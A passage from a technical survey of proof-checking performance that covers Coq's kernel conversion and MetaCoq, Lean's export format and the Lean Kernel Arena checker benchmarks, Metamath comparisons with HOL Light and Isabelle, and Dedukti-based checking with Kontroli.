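Prop is the type of logical statements. The kernel works out the type of this program and compares it with the theorem:

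1. The first input, P, is a statement. The second, p, is a proof of P.
2. The function returns p, so its result is a proof of P.
3. The whole function therefore has the type "for every statement P, P → P".
4. This matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the function returned P instead of p, its type would be "for every statement P, P → Prop". The comparison in the last step would then fail, because the function would return a statement where the theorem requires a proof.

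Using an earlier theorem means calling a function. If f proves "P implies Q" and p proves P, then the program f p proves Q. The kernel works out what p proves and compares it with P.

### Letting the kernel calculate

The two sides of such a comparison don't have to look the same. They only have to be convertible, which means that they compute to the same expression. Färber (2022), in *Safe, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting*, gives the rule for Dedukti's logic, and Coq's is similar. If t has type A, B is a valid type, and A and B reduce to a common expression, then t also has type B. The proof term doesn't mention that the rule has been at work. The kernel notices that A and B differ and does the reductions itself, using steps such as these:

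- applying a function to its input
- replacing a defined name with its definition
- choosing the branch that fits in a case distinction
- unrolling a recursive function by one call

Coq has a basic proof called eq_refl, which shows that any object equals itself. Applied to 1024, it proves 1024 = 1024. The kernel also accepts this as a proof of 2^10 = 1024, because it calculates 2^10, gets 1024, and finds that the two statements agree.

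Coq's basic natural numbers are unary, so 1024 is 0 with 1,024 successor symbols in front of it. Writing out the calculation of 2^10 from the usual recursive definitions of addition, multiplication and powers would take 2,107 equations. Doubling a number *m* takes 2*m* + 6 equations, so the ten doublings from 1 to 1024 take 2,106, and 2^0 = 1 takes one more. Each equation would also need extra steps to carry it through the surrounding expression, as in Isabelle. Binary numbers shorten the calculation greatly in any system, but a system without conversion still has to list the remaining steps.

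Coq leaves these steps out of the proof, but its kernel must still perform them. The statement 2^20 = 2^10 × 2^10 has a one-step proof of nearly the same length, although each side now stands for more than a million successor symbols. Writing out the evaluation of the left side alone would take about 2.1 million equations.

The size of a Coq proof therefore puts no useful limit on the time needed to check it, and Coq has no bound comparable to Metamath Zero's. The kernel accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function always finishes, but finishing can take longer than anyone could wait. For example, a few lines can define a function that computes towers of powers, and a tower of five 2s, 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), has 19,729 decimal digits. A system that automatically accepts or rejects Coq proofs needs a time limit, which will occasionally cause it to reject a valid proof.

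Adding processors may not speed up a single long calculation. Färber wrote Kontroli, a checker for part of Dedukti's language, and tried dividing reduction among several threads, but the overhead made this slower than using one thread. Checking different proofs at the same time worked much better. With eight threads, the most time-consuming part of checking ran up to 6.6 times as fast.

### Choosing what to compute first

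When the kernel compares two expressions, it tries to compute as little as it can. *Touring the MetaCoq Project (Invited Paper)* (Sozeau, 2021) describes how it reduces each expression only far enough to see its outermost part, compares those parts, and then turns to the pieces inside. When both sides call the same function, it compares the inputs before it unfolds the function, so it can accept 2^1000 = 2^1000 without calculating either side.

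Comparing arguments before unfolding the function sometimes wastes work. Let f be a function that returns 0 for every input, and take the statement f(2^20) = f(3^12). Since f appears on both sides, the kernel first compares 2^20 with 3^12, which may take a great deal of arithmetic. When that comparison fails, it unfolds f and reduces both sides to 0.

Metamath Zero avoids such detours because its proof files list every unfolding. Coq's tactics also unfold and simplify expressions, but the kernel gets no record of those steps and, according to *Notes from the CoqPL 2024 Q/A session*, has to work out from scratch why two expressions are convertible. Coq checks the finished proof at the command Qed. This check should normally take no longer than running the tactics, but without that record it can take much longer, in bad cases exponentially so.

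The order in which the kernel compares the inputs of a call also matters. *Performance experiments*, a page on the Coq wiki, describes a failed attempt to skip comparing the input types of two functions. The comparison looked redundant because functions of the same type must have inputs of the same type. But the kernel compares a call's inputs from right to left, so it could reach the two functions before comparing the types that come earlier in the call. Comparing the input types had been catching mismatches early, and without that check the kernel found them later.

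A Coq developer, ppedrot (2026), in *[experiment] Convert stack in the right order except for application nodes*, tried another order on more than 40 packages in May 2026. One line of the HoTT (homotopy type theory) library took 7,096 seconds, or nearly two hours, instead of 0.056. The whole library took 7,254 seconds instead of 158. Other lines became faster, including one in the proof of the odd order theorem that went from 8.9 seconds to 0.03.

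The next day, ppedrot confined the new order to the kernel, and the slowdown disappeared. HoTT took 159 seconds, and no package that finished building was more than 3% slower. The extra hours had come from conversion tests that Coq runs outside the kernel while constructing a proof. The new order made hardly any difference to the kernel's own checks in these packages. A few packages, including the four-colour theorem, did not build in the second run, so they may behave differently.

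### Compiled files and the separate checker

After processing a script, Coq writes a .vo file that contains the definitions, statements and proof terms in binary form, along with notations and other data that later scripts need. A script that imports the file can use its theorems without rerunning their tactics.

A separate program, coqchk (now called rocqchk), reads .vo files and type-checks their contents. Arch Linux's *ROCQCHK(1)* lists the causes of failure, including a missing library, corrupted content and a type error. The program normally checks everything the requested file depends on, but the manual page also lists an option to skip dependencies. Another option prints the assumptions behind the checked files, which a gate needs to catch invented axioms, as with Metamath. Coqchk shares much of its code with Coq's kernel, so like lean4checker it can catch a bad file but may repeat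 a kernel error.

The stored proofs of Coq's standard library are fairly small. Arch Linux's *rocq-stdlib 9.2.0-1* package, built on 9 September 2026, is a 22.5 MB download and takes up 68.2 MB once installed, which is an upper limit on the total size of its .vo files. The Coq translation of HOL Light's base library came to about 1 GB. The comparison is rough, because the translation was text rather than binary data and the two libraries cover different mathematics. But the translated proofs also spell out a lot of reasoning about equality that a proof written for Coq could leave to conversion.

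### Build times

The benchmark ppedrot used also timed unmodified Coq. The following figures come from the 4 May 2026 run, which used that day's development version. The results don't include the processor type.

| Library | Processor time | Instructions | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard library | 7 min 17 s | 1.6 trillion | 0.65 GB |
| Mathematical Components, eight packages | 14 min 38 s | 6.3 trillion | 2.1 GB |
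| Odd order theorem | 10 min 13 s | 4.3 trillion | 2.7 GB |
| Four-colour theorem | 22 min 35 s | 12.4 trillion | 1.0 GB |

The times are user time summed over all cores, and the figures for Mathematical Components are totals for the eight packages, except for memory. The first three times changed by about 1% or less in the second run. By the odd order theorem, every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means it can be put together from commutative groups. The proof relies on Mathematical Components, and building both takes about 25 minutes, not counting the smaller packages they need.

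Lean Kernel Arena converts instruction counts to time at a fixed rate of 6.0 billion instructions per second, which can distort comparisons because the actual rate varies. The standard library ran at about 3.6 billion instructions per second and the four-colour theorem at about 9.2 billion. At the arena's rate, the standard library would take 4 minutes 21 seconds and the four-colour theorem 34 minutes 33 seconds, or about eight times as long. The four-colour theorem actually took about three times as long as the standard library.

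All these build times include running tactics, so they aren't directly comparable with the 33.7 minutes that Lean's official checker takes for Mathlib. If checking takes no longer than running the tactics, as the rule of thumb from the CoqPL session suggests, the kernel accounts for at most half the build, or about five minutes for the odd order theorem. Coqchk's time could differ, because it also has to load the .vo files and checks dependencies by default.

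The rule is least likely to hold for the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. The Coq proof contains a program that tests 633 map configurations, together with a proof that the theorem follows if every test succeeds. The kernel runs the program by conversion. A proof with the tests written out would have to include every step of the program's run.

### Faster ways to compute

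Coq's default algorithm delays each calculation until it needs the result. This suits ordinary proofs, where most calculations are unnecessary, but it is slow when a proof depends on a long one. Coq therefore offers two faster methods. The vm_compute method translates an expression into bytecode and runs it on a virtual machine, while native_compute uses the OCaml compiler to produce machine code.

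A cast in the proof term marks where the kernel should use one of these methods. The cast adds almost nothing to the size of the proof and in theory does not affect whether the proof is valid, but Sozeau notes that checking the same proof with the default algorithm might be infeasible.

Leaving computation to the kernel increases the amount of code that users have to trust. In 2021, Sozeau put the kernel at around 20,000 lines of OCaml, plus around 10,000 lines of C for the virtual machine. The C figure may be out of date, or may include more than a normal line count does, because the count given with Debian's *rocqchk.1* is only 2,644 lines of C for the entire source package of version 9.1.0. Users of native_compute also have to trust the whole OCaml compiler. Sozeau notes that, up to 2021, no error in that compiler had led to a contradiction in Coq.

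A checker that runs the virtual machine can recheck such a proof quickly, but an error in the virtual machine could make it accept an invalid proof, just as it could with the original kernel. A checker that uses only the default algorithm relies on less code but may never finish. The same tradeoff applies to coqchk when a .vo file contains these casts.

### MetaCoq: a checker with a correctness proof

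Coq has had about one critical bug a year, and a release on 2 February 2026 fixed another that led to contradictions (Rocq Prover, 2026). The MetaCoq project, now MetaRocq, aims to replace trust in the kernel's code with trust in a much shorter description of Coq's logic. Its members wrote that description in Coq, along with a type-checker that they proved follows it. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1,000 lines for the rules of typing and reduction, 20,000 for the verified checker and 150,000 for the theory behind it.

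*Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) proves that the checker is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts exactly what the rules allow. For conversion, this means that it correctly decides whether any two well-typed expressions are convertible. The work on completeness also uncovered a mistake in how Coq itself typed case distinctions, which the developers corrected in version 8.14.

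The proof assumes that every computation with well-typed terms terminates. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving this inside Coq. The version Tabareau and colleagues describe also takes the termination check for recursive functions as given, although work on a verified check is under way.

The checker covers most of Coq's core logic but leaves out three features:

- It has no module system, which Coq users need for packaging definitions and theorems into reusable units.
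- It has no template polymorphism, an older mechanism that lets one definition, such as that of lists, serve for types of different levels.
- It doesn't treat f and the function that maps x to f x as the same expression, a rule known as η-conversion.

These gaps are serious in practice. The standard library relies heavily on template polymorphism, so in 2021 the checker couldn't handle most of it. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a similar project for Lean, still gives the lack of η-conversion and template polymorphism as reasons MetaCoq could not verify the library. In September 2025, Tabareau and colleagues listed the theory of η-conversion as work in progress. The checker has nevertheless handled the opening files of the HoTT library, including one large proof about equivalences between types.

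The verified checker's speed was measured in a very small test. In 2020, the team converted an early version to OCaml and ran it on a proof from HoTT. It took 0.015 seconds on average over ten runs, about seven times as long as Coq's kernel, which took 0.002. The team attributed much of the difference to how the checker looked up definitions. It searched through a list and compared names character by character, while Coq used hash tables. Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker for Isabelle had much the same problem, which gets worse as a library grows.

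MetaCoq's checker also uses a simpler method than Coq to check the levels of types. To prevent paradoxes, Coq assigns types to numbered levels, usually without fixing the numbers. Each definition adds conditions such as "this level must be no higher than that one", and the kernel must check that some choice of numbers satisfies them all. MetaCoq's checker treats the conditions as a graph and looks for the longest paths through it, while Coq uses a more efficient method that extends earlier results as new conditions arrive. Tabareau and colleagues are working on an efficient algorithm with its own correctness proof.

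MetaCoq doesn't include the virtual machine or native_compute. It replaces each cast with a call to the identity function and then applies its ordinary conversion test. This preserves the proof's meaning, but a proof that needed the faster methods could take far too long to check.

Rebuilding the two main packages, which contain the theory and the checker, took about 17 minutes of processor time in the May 2026 benchmark. The rebuild confirms the correctness proof only for someone who trusts Coq's ordinary kernel to check it.

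## Lean: a multi-gigabyte export and many checkers

Lean's elaborator runs the tactics in a script, fills in whatever the author left implicit, and produces a proof term. For "P implies P", this is the same two-input function as in Coq. The elaborator passes the term and the theorem's statement to the kernel, which works out what the term proves and compares the result with the statement. The kernel's check took only about 4% of the time in Ullrich's breakdown of a Mathlib build, but it is the step an outside checker has to repeat.

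### What the kernel calculates for itself

Lean's kernel tests equality much as Coq's does, with steps that the proof term doesn't record. *Lean4Lean* describes a few functions that call one another to do the work. They compute an expression's type, simplify an expression until its outermost part is visible, and test whether two expressions are equal. If the kernel has already checked an expression, a quick mode computes its type without checking its parts again.

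Lean's kernel also has built-in arithmetic. Lean's logic defines natural numbers in unary, as Coq's does, but the kernel stores them in binary and uses compiled code for multiplication and several other functions. It can therefore check 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 with a single multiplication. It also stores text strings as bytes, although the logic defines them as lists of characters.

The compiled code must agree with the definitions it replaces. Carneiro's checker lean4lean therefore compares the basic definitions in Lean's core library with the ones it expects. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, this makes the checker sensitive to the version of Lean.

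Another rule, proof irrelevance, makes any two proofs of the same statement equal. For example, a positive number can be represented as a pair containing a number and a proof that it is greater than 0. In the pairs (3, h) and (3, k), the proofs h and k may be very different. To establish that the pairs are equal, Lean's kernel only has to check that h and k both prove 3 > 0, whereas Coq's basic conversion would have to compare h with k and might find that they differ.

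Structure eta is a rule about structures, which are objects made up of a fixed list of fields. If s is a structure with *n* fields, the rule is:

s ≡ mk(s.1, …, s.n)

Here mk builds a structure from its fields, and s.1 is the first field of s. A pair p is therefore equal to the pair built from p's first and second fields, even if p is a variable and the kernel has nothing to compute. This is useful in algebra, where a proof may split a ring into its fields and rebuild it from them.

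Lean's kernel generates a function called a recursor for every data type, and the elaborator translates recursive definitions into calls to recursors. The translated definitions can be much longer than the ones people write, but the kernel doesn't need Coq's test that every recursive function finishes.

Lean's equality test can still run forever. *Lean4Lean* gives a short example, based on a construction by Coquand and Abel, that combines proof irrelevance with other rules of the logic. The official kernel avoids most endless calculations with timeouts and depth limits. The Lean4lean checker stops after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions. This limit was high enough to check all of Mathlib when Carneiro wrote the paper.

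### What an export contains

Lean's export tool writes JSON, a common text format for structured data, with one entry per line. Each part of an expression has its own numbered entry, and later entries refer to earlier ones by number. In simplified form, an export of "P implies P" could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | the type Prop |
| 1 | the variable of the nearest enclosing function or "for all" |
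| 2 | a function with input type 1 and result 1 |
| 3 | a function with input type 0 and result 2 |
| 4 | the variable one level further out |
| 5 | "for all", with input type 1 and body 4 |
| 6 | "for all", with input type 0 and body 5 |
| 7 | a theorem with statement 6 and proof 3 |

Entries 1 and 4 identify variables by position (their de Bruijn index) instead of by name. Entry 2 uses entry 1 both as the input type, where it stands for P because p has not been introduced yet, and as the result, where it stands for p. The file can therefore share entries even between expressions about different variables.

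A real export is much longer because it includes everything a theorem depends on. In Breitner's thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), James Hanson gave the example of a basic fact about addition, n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Its proof in the source is the single word rfl, which means both sides compute to the same thing. The export is 572 lines long and includes the definitions of addition and the types involved.

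The 112.1 million lines of Mathlib's export average about 53 bytes each. According to a June 2026 talk on Lean's website, Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems. The export is therefore about 22 KB per theorem, including definitions and the parts of Lean's own libraries that Mathlib needs.

The export is 5.9 GB, nearly twice the size of Mathlib's compiled .olean files, which took up 3.1 GB in Ullrich's 2024 figures. Mathlib has grown since then, so the difference would probably be smaller for files from the same day. Outside checkers read the export, which is plain text. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, says that writing such a checker is "not an afternoon project" but is well within the reach of amateurs.

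### The arena's results

In February 2026, Lean Kernel Arena listed five checkers, including the official one. By 28 November it listed 36, counting variants of the same program, including some written in COBOL, Solidity and TeX. Of the 36, 25 checked the whole Mathlib export within the time limit of 68.7 minutes, and 19 were faster than the official checker.

The following processor times, which the arena calculates from instruction counts, come from the round in progress on that date.

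| Checker | Language | Time for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63.0 s | 5.0 GB |
| gruszka | Rust | 77.2 s | 2.7 GB |
| mathgraph | Rust | 87.4 s | 4.6 GB |
| rpylean | Python | 96.3 s | 4.4 GB |
| kefir | Rust | 5.68 min | 2.5 GB |
| con-agua | x86-64 assembly | 10.9 min | 11.7 GB |
| nanobruijn | Rust | 13.1 min | 6.8 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| official, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
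| kiota | Rust | 36.8 min | 6.3 GB |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
| tenet | C# | 47.3 min | 11.4 GB |

As with Metamath's verifiers, the programming language explains little of the difference in speed. Nano-lean and kiota are both written in Rust, but kiota takes 35 times as long. The assembly program takes about ten times as long as nano-lean. Rpylean, a Python program, comes fourth in the table, though it accepts four of the arena's invalid proofs.

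Some of these programs would finish sooner than their processor times suggest, because they run on several threads. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* lists a setting of four threads. If the work divided evenly among them, nanoda's 16 minutes of processor time would take four minutes by the clock.

Lean4lean is a rewrite of the official kernel in Lean, so Carneiro can prove theorems about its code. The published version of *Lean4Lean* reports that the rewrite runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. The arena's results mostly agree, showing it 20% slower on Mathlib and 45% slower on CSLib, a computer science library. It uses as much memory as the official checker on Mathlib, as expected, since both programs store expressions in the same data structure.

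### How the faster checkers save work

The official checker executes about 12 trillion instructions on the Mathlib export, or 108,000 per line. Nano-lean executes about 3,400 per line, including those for reading the file. A checker can reduce the count by using fewer instructions for each step or by skipping steps.

A checker can avoid repeating steps by caching, which means saving results for later use. Suppose e1 is the pair (a, a), e2 is the pair (e1, e1), and so on up to e30. With sharing, a file needs only a few entries per level, but e30 written out in full would contain more than a billion copies of a. A checker that saves the type of each pair computes 30 types, while one that follows every reference again computes more than a billion. The official kernel also has caches, so something else must explain its disadvantage, perhaps how often it can reuse a saved result.

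Variables can prevent such reuse. De Bruijn indices work well in a file but are awkward in calculations, because the same number can mean different variables in different places. The official kernel therefore gives a variable a fresh name each time it goes inside a function. The same variable may be x17 on the first visit and x42 on the second, so the expressions inside look different and the kernel can't reuse a result saved on the first visit.

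Nanoda instead numbers variables from the outside in, so a variable at a given depth gets the same number on every visit. Its author, Chris Bailey, wrote in Breitner's thread that this probably helps with caching in some places, but called the explanation speculative.

Nanobruijn, an experimental offshoot of nanoda, keeps the de Bruijn indices throughout. Normally, when an expression moves inside three more functions, every index that points outside the expression has to increase by 3. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, the program instead leaves the expression unchanged and stores the number 3 beside the pointer to it. This takes the same short time however large the expression is, and copies that differ only by such a shift can share one place in memory.

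On app-lam, one of the arena's performance tests, nanoda takes 4.3 seconds and nanobruijn takes 32 milliseconds. On Mathlib, nanobruijn reduces the time only from 16.0 to 13.1 minutes, and it uses more memory. Lazy shifting, together with nanobruijn's changes to caching, seems to fix a severe problem that seldom occurs in ordinary proofs.

Bailey attributed nanoda's speed mainly to its having only one job, which lets it use plainer data structures and simpler memory management. The official kernel uses the elaborator's format for expressions, which can hold details that only people and tactics use, such as the printed names of variables. On Mathlib, the official kernel needs 88 bytes of memory per line of the export, compared with 53 for nanoda and 24 for gruszka.

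Smaller expressions also let more of a proof fit into the processor's fast cache memory. The arena's times don't reflect this benefit, because an instruction counts the same whether it runs immediately or waits for data. On a real machine, Gruszka could therefore be closer to nano-lean in speed than the table shows, or even faster.

### Deciding what to compare first

The order in which a checker unfolds definitions can matter more than how long each step takes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/identical-nesting"* describes a small example from a 2026 paper by Courant and Leroy. The function f0 returns its input, f1 applies f0 twice, f2 applies f1 twice, and so on, so one application of f4 expands into 16 applications of f0. In the test, a checker must compare 30 nested applications of f4 with an identical expression.

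A checker that compares the two sides before unfolding anything needs about 30 steps. One that unfolds first must work through 480 applications of f0 on each side. If it can unfold either side at each step, the number of possible pairs of half-unfolded expressions grows exponentially with the nesting. Nano-lean passes the test in 0.56 milliseconds. The official checker takes 32.5 milliseconds, but nearly all of that is startup time, since Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows about the same time for trivial files. Overfull, the checker in TeX, takes 21 seconds.

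Both nano-lean and the official checker therefore avoid this trap, but they differ on other tests. The ite-taken-branch test contains an if-then-else expression, and its name suggests that a checker should evaluate only the branch it needs. The official checker takes 19.4 seconds on this 4.3 MB file, nano-lean 40 milliseconds, and gruszka 49. Mathgraph takes 2.9 seconds, more than 70 times as long as nano-lean, but it is only 39% slower than nano-lean on Mathlib. Whatever makes nano-lean so fast on this test therefore can't be the main reason for its lead on Mathlib.

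A checker can also save time when it applies proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal. Normally it has to work out what each proof proves and compare the two statements. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a variant of nanoda that skips this comparison in certain cases. Suppose it is comparing f(a, h, b) with f(a′, h′, b′), where h and h′ are proofs, and it already knows that both calls are well typed. If it finds that a equals a′, then h and h′ must prove the same statement, so it only has to compare b and b′.

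In an earlier round, sonanoda took 41% less time than the official checker on Cedar, a project about a language for access rules. Nanoda itself takes about half the official checker's time, so the shortcut probably contributed little. The shortcut might help more in a library whose structures contain many proofs.

### Why the lead is largest on Mathlib

The other large exports in the arena may also help explain the 32-fold gain. The nano-lean times for the first four libraries below are calculated from the arena's published ratios.

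| Library | Export size | Official | lean4lean | nano-lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init, Lean's core library | 332 MB | 66.9 s | 94.5 s | 3.9 s |
| Std, the standard library | 557 MB | 1.85 min | 2.53 min | 6.2 s |
| Cedar | 863 MB | 2.45 min | 3.27 min | 9.8 s |
| CSLib | 2.3 GB | 9.43 min | 13.7 min | 23 s |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 40.3 min | 63.0 s |

Nano-lean processes all five exports at about 85 to 100 MB per second. The official checker runs at 5 or 6 MB per second on the three smaller ones and 2.9 on Mathlib. Nano-lean is 15 to 18 times as fast on the smaller libraries, and its advantage doubles on Mathlib, mainly because the official checker is slower there.

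Faster steps and better reuse of saved results plausibly make nano-lean about 15 times faster on almost any proof. Mathlib's proofs may then add slow equality tests, which nano-lean mostly avoids. Because its rate is nearly constant, reading the file and passing once over each entry could make up a large part of its remaining work. Metamath-knife processes set.mm at a similar rate, about 90 MB per second if the file was close to 50 MB in October 2025, though on a different machine.

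### Small files that take many seconds

For all these libraries, a larger export took longer to check. This isn't true of every Lean proof because a short proof can require a long calculation, as in Coq. Two of the arena's performance tests show how much the result can depend on the checker. Most times in this table are again calculated from the arena's ratios.

| Checker | app-lam, 1.2 MB | proj-applied-struct, 111 KB | Invalid version of proj-applied-struct, 111 KB |
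|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | 6.9 ms | 1.2 ms | 2.6 s |
| mathgraph | 13 ms | 2.4 ms | 0.85 s |
| gruszka | 74 ms | 2.8 ms | 1.0 s |
| nanobruijn | 32 ms | 10.5 s | 10 s |
| nanoda | 4.3 s | 12.7 s | 13 s |
| official | 4.87 s | 14.0 s | 4.69 s |
| tenet | 7.2 s | 60 s | 117 s |

On app-lam, nano-lean is about 700 times as fast as the official checker. On proj-applied-struct, which is about a tenth the size of app-lam, it is more than 11,000 times as fast. At the 250 KB per second it achieves on app-lam, the official checker would need about six and a half hours to check Mathlib, nearly twelve times as long as it actually takes.

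A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. Suppose both sides of an equation take the same field from a complicated structure, written slightly differently on each side. A checker can compare the two structures piece by piece, or it can calculate the field on each side, which may take millions of steps. The times for proj-applied-struct are consistent with the checkers at the top of the table comparing the structures first and the others calculating the field.

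The invalid version is almost the same size, but nano-lean takes about 2,000 times as long to reject it as to accept the valid one. A quick comparison can show that two expressions are equal but cannot show that they differ, so the checker probably has to calculate further before it can reject the proof. Lean4lean rejects even the valid version, after 0.78 seconds, possibly because it reaches its limit on nested calls.

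No checker is the fastest on every test. On unfold-before-literal, a 66 KB file, nano-lean takes 2.6 seconds and kefir takes 3.3 milliseconds, but on Mathlib kefir is more than five times slower than nano-lean. On gf3-matrix-product, a 782 KB file, gruszka is a third slower than the official checker.

Memory use can be just as hard to predict. The official checker needs about 7.8 GB of memory and 35.5 seconds to check magma-list-deep-n36, a file of only 1.2 MB. A limit on file size therefore gives little protection against proofs like this one, and anyone who checks Lean proofs from strangers also needs limits on time and memory.

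### Kernel time and build time

The arena's figure of 33.7 minutes for the official checker is nearly three times the roughly 12 minutes that Lean's kernel took in Ullrich's January 2024 build. The arena's lower conversion rate accounts for part of the difference. Mathlib has also grown since 2024, and the arena's check includes reading the export and checking the parts of Lean's own libraries that Mathlib needs.

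Even so, 33.7 minutes is about a ninth of that build's 5 hours of single-core time, and nano-lean's 63 seconds is less than a 280th. The library has grown since 2024, so building it in 2026 probably takes longer, which would make both fractions smaller.

Building can take less elapsed time than checking. With 32 threads, Ullrich's build finished in about 21 minutes, sooner than the official checker would on one core at the arena's rate. The checking times also exclude producing the export. Someone who has only the scripts must first run the build and write out the 5.9 GB file, so a fast checker saves the most time for people who receive the export.

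## The same mathematics measured in several systems

Mathlib and set.mm contain different theorems, so we can't tell from their checking times how much of the difference comes from the proof systems. Comparing proofs of the same theorem reduces this uncertainty, as does running one checker on libraries from several systems.

### Two theorems, each proved in two systems

*Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (Carneiro, 2016) describes Metamath proofs of both theorems, which Carneiro finished in May and June 2016. Dirichlet's theorem says that if A and N have no common factor, the sequence A, A + N, A + 2N and so on contains infinitely many primes. The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/log x, approaches 1 as x grows. John Harrison had proved Dirichlet's theorem in HOL Light in 2010, and Jeremy Avigad and colleagues had proved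 the prime number theorem in Isabelle in 2004. Question marks in the table indicate Carneiro's estimates.

| | Dirichlet, Metamath | Dirichlet, HOL Light | Prime number theorem, Metamath | Prime number theorem, Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 2 weeks | 5 days | 5 weeks | 12 weeks? |
| Lines of source | 3,595 | 1,183 | 5,100 | 19,713 |
| Compressed source, bytes | 109,683 | 11,762 | 156,226 | 97,470 |
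| Compressed informal proof, bytes | 5,500? | 2,524 | 20,350? | 20,350? |
| Formal size divided by informal size | 19.9? | 4.66 | 7.67? | 4.78? |
| Verification time | 0.18 s | 450 s | 0.23 s | 1,800 s? |

On these figures, Metamath is 2,500 times as fast as HOL Light and about 7,800 times as fast as Isabelle. But the Metamath verifier only checks stored proofs, while HOL Light and Isabelle rerun proof scripts and repeat the searches in them.

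The Flyspeck project gives a rough idea of how much time the searches take. Its main HOL Light proof took 7.5 times as long to replay from scripts as from recorded kernel steps. If the same factor applied to Dirichlet's theorem, Metamath would still be more than 300 times as fast as HOL Light. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because Metamath checks a derived rule once, whereas HOL Light usually repeats the rule's kernel calls at every use.

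Carneiro warns that "these statistics should not be given undue credence", because many other factors differ between the proofs. He doesn't name the machines or the Metamath verifier. In his table he lists 450 seconds for HOL Light without a question mark, but in the text he writes that he has no exact data for that system and puts the time at "minutes to hours".

The Metamath times also seem to exclude the library that the two proofs depend on. In June 2016, metamath.exe took 4.8 seconds to check all of set.mm on a laptop. If the HOL Light and Isabelle times include loading their libraries, 4.8 seconds would be a fairer figure for Metamath. HOL Light would then take 94 times as long as Metamath, and Isabelle 375 times as long. These ratios are less than a twentieth of the original ones.

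The size comparison depends on whether proofs are measured in lines or in compressed bytes. The Metamath proof of the prime number theorem has about a quarter as many lines as the Isabelle proof, but it is 1.6 times as large when both are compressed. The compressed Metamath proof of Dirichlet's theorem is about nine times as large as the compressed HOL Light proof. A line of Metamath contains about 30 bytes of compressed data, compared with 10 for HOL Light and 5 for Isabelle. Carneiro explains that Metamath stores its proofs in a form that is already largely compressed, while HOL Light and Isabelle scripts are plain text.

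Harrison's informal proof of Dirichlet's theorem was also less than half as long as the one Carneiro used. If each formal proof is divided by the size of its informal source, the Metamath proof is only about four times as large as the HOL Light proof. The comparison for the prime number theorem is cleaner, because both formal proofs follow Atle Selberg's 1949 argument. Harrison had also proved that theorem in HOL Light, in 2009, but he used complex analysis that set.mm didn't yet contain.

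The Metamath figures are for whole proof objects, and the others are for scripts. Isabelle's tactics can generate large proof terms, so a complete proof only 1.6 times the size of a script is very compact by comparison.

### One checker for several libraries

Dedukti's language can represent the rules of many logics, so a checker for it can process proofs from different systems. Färber explains how this works with "P implies P". The translation first declares a type of statements, called prop, and writes "x implies y" as imp x y. It declares prf x as the type of proofs of x, and adds a rule for the arrow:

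prf (imp x y) ↪ prf x → prf y

The rule tells the checker to treat a proof of "x implies y" as a function from proofs of x to proofs of y. The theorem then has the same two-input function as its proof that it has in Coq and Lean:

imp_refl : Π x : prop. prf (imp x x)

imp_refl ↪ λ x : prop. λ p : prf x. p

Färber tested his checker, Kontroli, on material from three proof assistants. One of them is Matita, whose logic is close to Coq's.

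| Source | Content | Size in Dedukti's language |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | standard library up to finite Cartesian products | 2.0 GB |
| Isabelle/HOL | standard library up to the theory of lists | 2.5 GB |
| Matita | Fermat's little theorem | 2.0 MB |

He left out Coq because its translation relies on a kind of rewriting that Kontroli doesn't support. None of the material came from Metamath or Lean. He ran the tests on a cluster with 56 Intel Haswell processors at 2.2 GHz and 120 GB of memory.

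Kontroli took 306 seconds to process the Isabelle file on one thread, and 87 seconds without type checking, the main part of verifying the proofs. Eight threads cut type checking from 219 to 33 seconds, the 6.6-fold gain mentioned earlier, but the total fell only to 120 seconds. The remaining work is sequential, so more threads couldn't bring the total below 87 seconds. Parallel checking also used much more memory, because several large proofs could be in memory at once.

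The HOL Light file gained much less from extra threads. Two threads made type checking 1.4 times as fast, and going from four to eight brought no significant improvement. Färber found that the file's entries are smaller than Isabelle's, and the time needed to give a thread a new task matters more when the task is short. Both libraries use higher-order logic and were checked with the same program, so the difference comes from how each export divides its proofs.

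Checking time also depends on the program. Kontroli was faster than Dedukti's own checker on all three files and on two collections of proofs from automatic provers, one of which it checked in 62% of the time. In *Terms for Efficient Proof Checking and Parsing*, Färber (2023) improved Kontroli further by storing short-lived expressions differently from long-lived ones. The new version can check proofs in parallel without the overhead that had slowed the earlier one.

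### What translation adds

Using one checker removes differences between kernels, such as their programming languages and data structures. The remaining differences come from the logic, the library, the way the original system builds its proofs, and the translation.

Translating a proof from OpenTheory to Dedukti can by itself make it several times larger. OpenTheory's trans instruction takes proofs of s = t and t = u from the stack and derives s = u. In Dedukti, the same step lists the type of the expressions, the expressions s, t and u, and the two proofs. *ProofCloud* reports that the compressed files for the entire OpenTheory repository grew from 4,377 KB to 15,637 KB, a factor of 3.6. On a 3.3 GHz Intel i5-4590, translation took 72 seconds and checking took 33 seconds.

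Different translators also produce files of different sizes. Färber's HOL Light file is 2.0 GB, although it leaves out the end of the standard library. Blanqui's translation of the whole base library is 1.3 GB after he shortened the proofs. Neither figure can therefore serve as the size of a proof in higher-order logic.

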